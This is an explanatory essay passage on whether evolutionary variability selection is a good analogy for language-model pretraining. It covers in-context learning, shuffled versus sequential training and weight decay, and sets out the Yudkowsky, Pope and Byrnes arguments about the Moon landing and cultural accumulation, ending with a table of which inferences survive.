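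Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on many environments, such as broken software with tests that check the repair. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* discusses Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, a platform for sharing them. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research is sceptical that better environments will speed up progress beyond the existing trend, which it already considers fast. No developer appears to have published an experiment that keeps the amount of reinforcement learning fixed and varies only the number of environments.

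One experiment links training data to search, although it varied the content of the data and not its breadth. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small language models on a number puzzle. For example, the model has to make 41 from 2, 5, 6 and 9, and one answer is 5 × 6 + 9 + 2. The model works in writing, trying combinations and backing up when they fail. The same procedure works for any target, so this is a simple retargetable search. A version of Alibaba's Qwen improved a lot with reinforcement learning, whereas a version of Meta's Llama of the same size soon stopped improving. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack before this training.

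The researchers then gave Llama worked examples of checking and backtracking, and it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers helped just as much, so the model was learning the habit of searching rather than the solutions. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits also worked. Both models had started from broad web-scale text, but Llama seems to have needed more examples of search than that text provided.

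## Does pretraining breadth play the same selective role as a variable environment?

A training corpus stays fixed while a network trains on it, so pretraining isn't literally a changing environment. The network encounters variety because it sees different parts of the corpus one after another. In Potts's hypothesis, the conditions themselves change, and traits that were once advantageous stop being so. The two kinds of variety could still favour general mechanisms in the same way, but that depends on how quickly the variety arrives, what disadvantages a general mechanism has and where the variety comes from.

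### New between sequences, stable within them

Stephens's condition for learning was that the world changes between lifetimes but stays stable within each one. This carries over to pretraining if we treat a sequence of text as a lifetime and the weights as genes. The capital of France is the same in every document, so a network can store it in its weights. "The defendant" is a different person in each court ruling but the same person throughout it, so the network has to get the name from the ruling's opening lines. If the name changed at random from sentence to sentence, neither stored knowledge nor earlier text would help the network predict it.

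Chan and colleagues' networks behaved roughly as this predicts, since they learned in context only when the characters were numerous and recurred within a sequence. But each character kept its label throughout training, so the environment didn't change between "lives", and the novelty came from the number of characters. This is closer to Dridi and Lehmann's model, in which the world is unchanging but contains many challenges, than to Stephens's. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, selection favoured learning only if challenges recurred soon and far outnumbered what the genes could store, which corresponds to burstiness and a large number of characters. The match isn't exact, since animals in the model give up a memory slot to learn, while Nguyen and Reddy's networks learned to look back at the context because memorising many items took too long.

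Potts's climate shifts fit this condition poorly. When 420 generations pass between changes, a lineage's environment is regular within each life but almost never new from one life to the next, and under those conditions the fixed eater beat the learner. To reproduce this in pretraining, a developer would have to train only on court rulings for 420 updates and then only on recipes for another 420. Ordinary pretraining is closer to a landscape where the young grow up somewhere unlike their parents' home, or to a world with more foods and dangers than genes can store.

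It's debatable whether a sequence should stand for a life. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) instead compares the genome to the training code, the connections between neurons to the weights, and the firing of neurons to the activations, which are the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads. Under this comparison, a sequence is more like a few minutes of thought, and training is more like growing up.

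The match with Stephens's condition still holds after this change, because the condition requires only a slow process that stores things and a fast one that responds to the current situation. But in Pope's arrangement both processes happen within one person's head, so the match is not evidence about how brains evolved.

### Shuffled and sequential training

Developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so each batch mixes many kinds of document. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 documents and one in a hundred documents in the corpus is a court ruling. The chance that a batch contains none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Even a kind of text that makes up one document in a thousand appears in about 63% of batches. A mechanism that helps with rulings therefore never has to last through hundreds of updates in which it is useless, so the slow-change problem hardly arises.

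One might also expect mixing environments to remove the generalist's advantage. In the earlier example, generalists beat wet-country specialists because growth multiplies over time, so the geometric mean is the relevant average. If wet and dry places existed side by side and offspring scattered over both, the arithmetic mean would matter instead, and the specialist would win by 0.95 to 0.90.

In pretraining, though, the geometric mean matters again, because the loss function scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean. Suppose one network gives the right token a probability of 0.8 in recipes and 0.1 in computer code, and another gives it 0.4 in both. The specialist has the higher ordinary average, 0.45 against 0.40, but its geometric mean is only about 0.28, so the generalist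 has the lower loss. This rewards doing tolerably on everything, which is quite close to what Potts thinks climate rewarded. It doesn't reward having a single mechanism for everything, because a network with enough capacity can hold separate good predictors for recipes and code.

Training in sequence is much more like Potts's valley. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, and then 17 that involved adding two. As the network learned the second set it rapidly lost the first, though the old answers were still correct. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues' networks are more relevant here because they lost a general rule, once their training narrowed to a set of sums small enough that memorising them was more efficient. A long stay in one habitat could remove versatility for the same reason, since versatility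 may still work there but something that takes fewer resources works too.

A network probably recovers from such a spell more easily than a population does. When the last carrier of a gene variant dies, the population loses the variant until a mutation recreates it, whereas weights shrink or drift gradually and later training can push them back. Wen and colleagues' model lost and regained the ability to subtract within 40 billion tokens. This happened on shuffled data, so even good mixing doesn't completely protect a general mechanism.

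Sequential change can also help if it is fast enough, as it did for Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits, but the circuits' goals switched 21 times as often as East African rainfall reverses. People also learn in sequence, because their experiences don't come in random order. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found that people learned better when diverse examples came early, while their transformers did not, so findings about the order of training may not transfer between brains and networks.

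### What takes the place of metabolic cost

Brain tissue uses energy whether or not its owner learns anything. A network of fixed size does the same number of calculations per token whatever its weights contain, so a memorised answer adds nothing to the energy needed to run it. The price of electricity limits how large a network developers train, but they normally choose the size before training starts, and gradient descent then can't save energy by using less of the network. Something other than energy use therefore has to discourage memorising.

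A network's limited capacity discourages some memorization. Patel estimates that Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training data. Ordinary web text takes more than a bit per token even when compressed very well, so the weights could hold well under a tenth of the corpus word for word. But this limit applies to the corpus as a whole, and the network can still memorize thousands of items such as popular poems and famous dates using a negligible share of its weights. Nguyen and Reddy found that learning speed also matters.

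Weight decay is the closest analogue to metabolism, because it shrinks a mechanism's weights at every step, whether or not the network uses the mechanism. With a step size of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, both ordinary settings for large models, a weight that does nothing useful shrinks by 0.001% per update and halves after about 69,000 updates. If versatility lowers a hominin's fitness by 1%, the ratio of versatile individuals to specialists halves after about 69 generations. So the pressure against an unused mechanism can be about a thousand times weaker per update in a network than per generation in a hominin population.

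The brain's energy needs and the networks' weight penalty also tend to push in opposite directions. In hominins the general mechanism needs more energy, since a large brain uses a lot and most inborn responses use very little. In Varma and colleagues' networks the list needed larger weights than the general rule, at least once it was long enough, so the penalty on weights favoured the rule. A brain that used less energy would presumably have made intelligence easier to evolve, whereas a list that needed smaller weights would make a general rule less likely to be learned. Anyone who argues that networks will rarely learn general mechanisms, because general intelligence needed a lot of energy and so rarely evolved, wrongly assumes that the weight penalty also works against general mechanisms.

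The genome's limited size is a better biological counterpart to the weight penalty, because it also makes long lists hard to keep. Yudkowsky claims that natural selection finds simpler solutions than gradient descent because it works through a much narrower information bottleneck. Pope sees no reason to expect this in a like-for-like comparison, since gradient descent already has strong biases towards simple functions. He thinks the bigger difference is that selection adjusted the settings of a learning process, while gradient descent adjusts the behaviour of the trained system itself. The genome's small size explains why humans have to learn so much of what they know after birth, but it doesn't show that their learning finds simpler solutions than a network's.

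### Variety that people wrote

Rainfall patterns don't depend on whether hominins can learn from them, but writers arrange text for readers. They define terms before using them and put the easy chapters first. They also stay on one subject for a while, which creates much of the regularity within documents that in-context learning needs.

Text also contains solutions. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the documents that most influenced answers to slope questions often demonstrated the procedure. Llama also searched much better after seeing worked examples of searching. A network in pretraining can learn from existing solutions, a bit like the Polar Inuit, who could learn to make kayaks from the migrants who arrived from Baffin Island. So the cultural niche seems a better model for pretraining than variability selection.

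In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes points out that early humans had a chicken-and-egg problem with culture, because nobody gained from sharing ideas without listeners or from listening without ideas to hear. AI developers start with a culture full of ideas, so their systems skip what may have been the hardest stage for hominins.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism about AI, Yudkowsky argues that human words expose only an outer layer of human thinking, and that the parts underneath can't go into any dataset. He concludes that imitating text is unlikely to produce a powerful system unless the system contains something that works out what the humans behind the words were thinking.

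If that is right, text can push a network towards reasoning in a way that changing rainfall can't, because the writer's reasoning helped determine the next word. A network that predicts the last line of a proof well has to do some of what the mathematician did, or have seen a similar proof. But this pressure depends on what the text is about and how carefully people wrote it, so a narrow corpus of careful arguments might push harder than a broad corpus of celebrity news, product listings and horoscopes.

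### The Moon landing as a case against breadth

There is also an argument that breadth may not be needed at all. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, yet humans have used machines to fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares similarly notes that humanity didn't need many generations of killing off the least successful rocket engineers before it landed on the Moon.

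Yudkowsky's explanation in *AGI Ruin* is that complicated thinking machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, which suits any orderly environment. There is something like a single right answer to what the world is like and to which actions would change it in a given way. A creature with a false belief makes wrong predictions and suffers for it, whether the belief is about an antelope or an orbit. So a process that optimises hard enough on almost any rich set of problems should produce the same core.

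Yudkowsky uses this to argue that an AI's abilities will spread further than its good behaviour. He doesn't apply it to training data, but if ancestral problems were enough to produce the core, a modest range of problems and a lot of optimisation might be enough for a network. The diversity of the internet would then be helpful but not necessary.

The companion page illustrates the core with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and the office. Beth learns the map, so she plans more slowly but can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic or even design a street layout for another town. Beth's advantage comes partly from her map of this town, which is useless in the next one, and partly from her ability to learn maps, which works in both. The Moon landing required our ancestors to have evolved Beth's ability to learn maps, but not to have inherited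 any knowledge of rockets.

*AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, as having passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without any human games. This shows how far narrow experience can take a system within one domain. The same algorithm learned chess, but the researchers had to train a new network from scratch, so only the algorithm was general, not the networks it produced.

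The premise that ancestral problems were narrow is also doubtful. Hominins had to deal with much more than spears, including tracking, poisons, fire, weather, illness, childcare, alliances and deceit. These problems covered a narrow range of subjects compared with the internet, but they may have varied a great deal in structure. Simulations by Kashtan, Parter and Alon suggest that shared structure prepares a lineage for new goals. Nobody has a way to count the distinct tasks in ancestral life or in a corpus.

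### Replies from culture

Pope answers that the Moon landing came from a long accumulation of knowledge. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into the common stock of knowledge, culture still advances around 100,000 times faster than genes. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. That is a guess, but the gap is so large that culture would still be faster even if the guess were badly wrong.

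Pope infers that humans became so general by widening their own "training data", a process sometimes called science, and not through a small change to the brain. The Apollo programme fits this description, since an isolated band of equally clever people wouldn't have reached the Moon. The roughly 400,000 people who worked on it drew on calculus and metallurgy learned from books and teachers, and some of the leading engineers had already built rockets for Germany in the Second World War.

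But a way to pass on knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Young animals of many species imitate their parents, and a beaver can inherit a dam, without anything like science following. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to be a source of detailed lessons about it. But Byrnes thinks progress requires producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those, and that Pope explains only the sharing.

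Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They get no new data, yet they come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, because they can tell which ideas hang together. If this is right, some of human generality comes from judgement that works without wider experience, which favours Yudkowsky's side. (The mathematicians did arrive with years of training in mathematics.)

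Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. OpenAI's models have since done so, and they may have developed some of the judgement he had in mind. But he claimed more broadly that humans have this judgement in every subject, including ones without an automatic checker, such as law, economics and military strategy. Proofs are only weak evidence that the models have it in those subjects.

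### Replies from learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks evolution set up a learning process, and that ancestral and modern humans are separate runs of that process on different data. In his view, it is a mistake to treat modern people as minds trained on the savanna and then put to work in a new world, because nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savanna. An Apollo engineer had the same kind of brain as a Stone Age toolmaker, plus two decades of schooling in the relevant subjects.

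Under this description, the Moon landing shows that narrow problems can be enough to select a general learner, but not that a learner with narrow experience will be general. Pope's parallel from AI is the transformer, which researchers designed for language but which can learn to recognise images, play games or process sound with almost no modification. Each of these abilities still needed its own training data. The relevant evidence on whether pretraining needs to be broad therefore comes from people with narrow upbringings, not from people whose ancestors faced narrow problems.

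There is some evidence that human abilities stay fairly close to human experience. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) notes that people are much worse at recognising faces upside down, even though turning a picture over doesn't make it more complex. People can learn to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects from new angles, but only after a lot of practice. Knowing Spanish makes Italian much easier to learn but barely helps with Mandarin.

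Hernandez-Garcia also compares evolution to a pre-trained model that each person inherits, whereas Pope believes people learn the vast majority of their knowledge during their own lives. If the comparison were right, variety in ancestral environments would play something like the role of pretraining breadth after all. But the genome is too small to hold much of what an adult knows, which limits how far the comparison can be right. The genome could still hold useful biases about what to attend to and what to expect.

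None of these replies fully answers Yudkowsky's argument, because the knowledge in a pretraining corpus was first worked out by people who couldn't have read it anywhere, and whose distant ancestors had no text at all. So learners without broad text can, between them, arrive at everything that broad text contains. This took billions of people and hundreds of thousands of years, and they could also use their senses to test ideas against the physical world. Breadth may therefore be unnecessary in principle and still be by far the quickest way for a network to acquire the same knowledge.

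### How much of the evolutionary comparison is left

In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope rejects both using the sudden rise of human abilities as evidence for a sudden rise in AI and attempts to keep evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. His view would also rule out the optimistic inference that broad text will make networks general because changeable environments made humans general. Byrnes is a little more permissive. He accepts evolution as proof that something is possible, but not as a way to predict how a particular learning algorithm will behave.

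In his 2021 post, Byrnes wrote that the full analogy requires an outer search that finds an inner algorithm and does most of the design work, and an inner algorithm that is intelligent without the search still running. He argued that people would design a generally intelligent learning algorithm themselves rather than search for one automatically, because learning algorithms rest on simple principles and take a lot of compute to run. Humans also never stop learning, and a person whose brain stopped updating would be like an amnesiac.

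In-context learning now meets the first two requirements on a small scale. Raventós and colleagues' networks learned something very close to ridge regression through gradient descent, without anyone programming it in. In 2021, Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but didn't think that kind of learning was enough by itself. The comparison with evolution is therefore strongest for the question of when training produces an in-context learner, and weaker for whole AI systems, which also keep storing knowledge in their weights as they train.

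| Inference from evolution to pretraining | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A learner forms where cases differ between lives, or sequences, and stay regular within each | Survives | Models of animals, experiments on flies and small networks all show it, and it needs only a slow process and a fast one |
| A reusable method wins when there are too many cases to store | Survives | In networks, limited room, slow memorising or weight decay can supply the limit |
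| A long uniform spell can remove a general solution | Survives for training in sequence | Shuffling mostly prevents such spells |
| More variety produces more general mechanisms | Weakens | Some kinds of variety make the general method harder to learn |
| A varied past prepares a learner for the unfamiliar | Weakens | It does so only where the new cases share structure with the old ones |
| Humans reached the Moon after narrow selection, so narrow training data could be enough | Weakens | Selection shaped the learner, and culture and schooling supplied broad data |
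| General mechanisms are costly, so training will resist them | Fails | Running costs don't depend on what the weights hold, and a penalty on weights can favour the general rule |
| Slow climate shifts made human minds general, so broad text will make networks general | Fails | The evidence for the first half is weak, and shuffled text varies on a completely different time scale |
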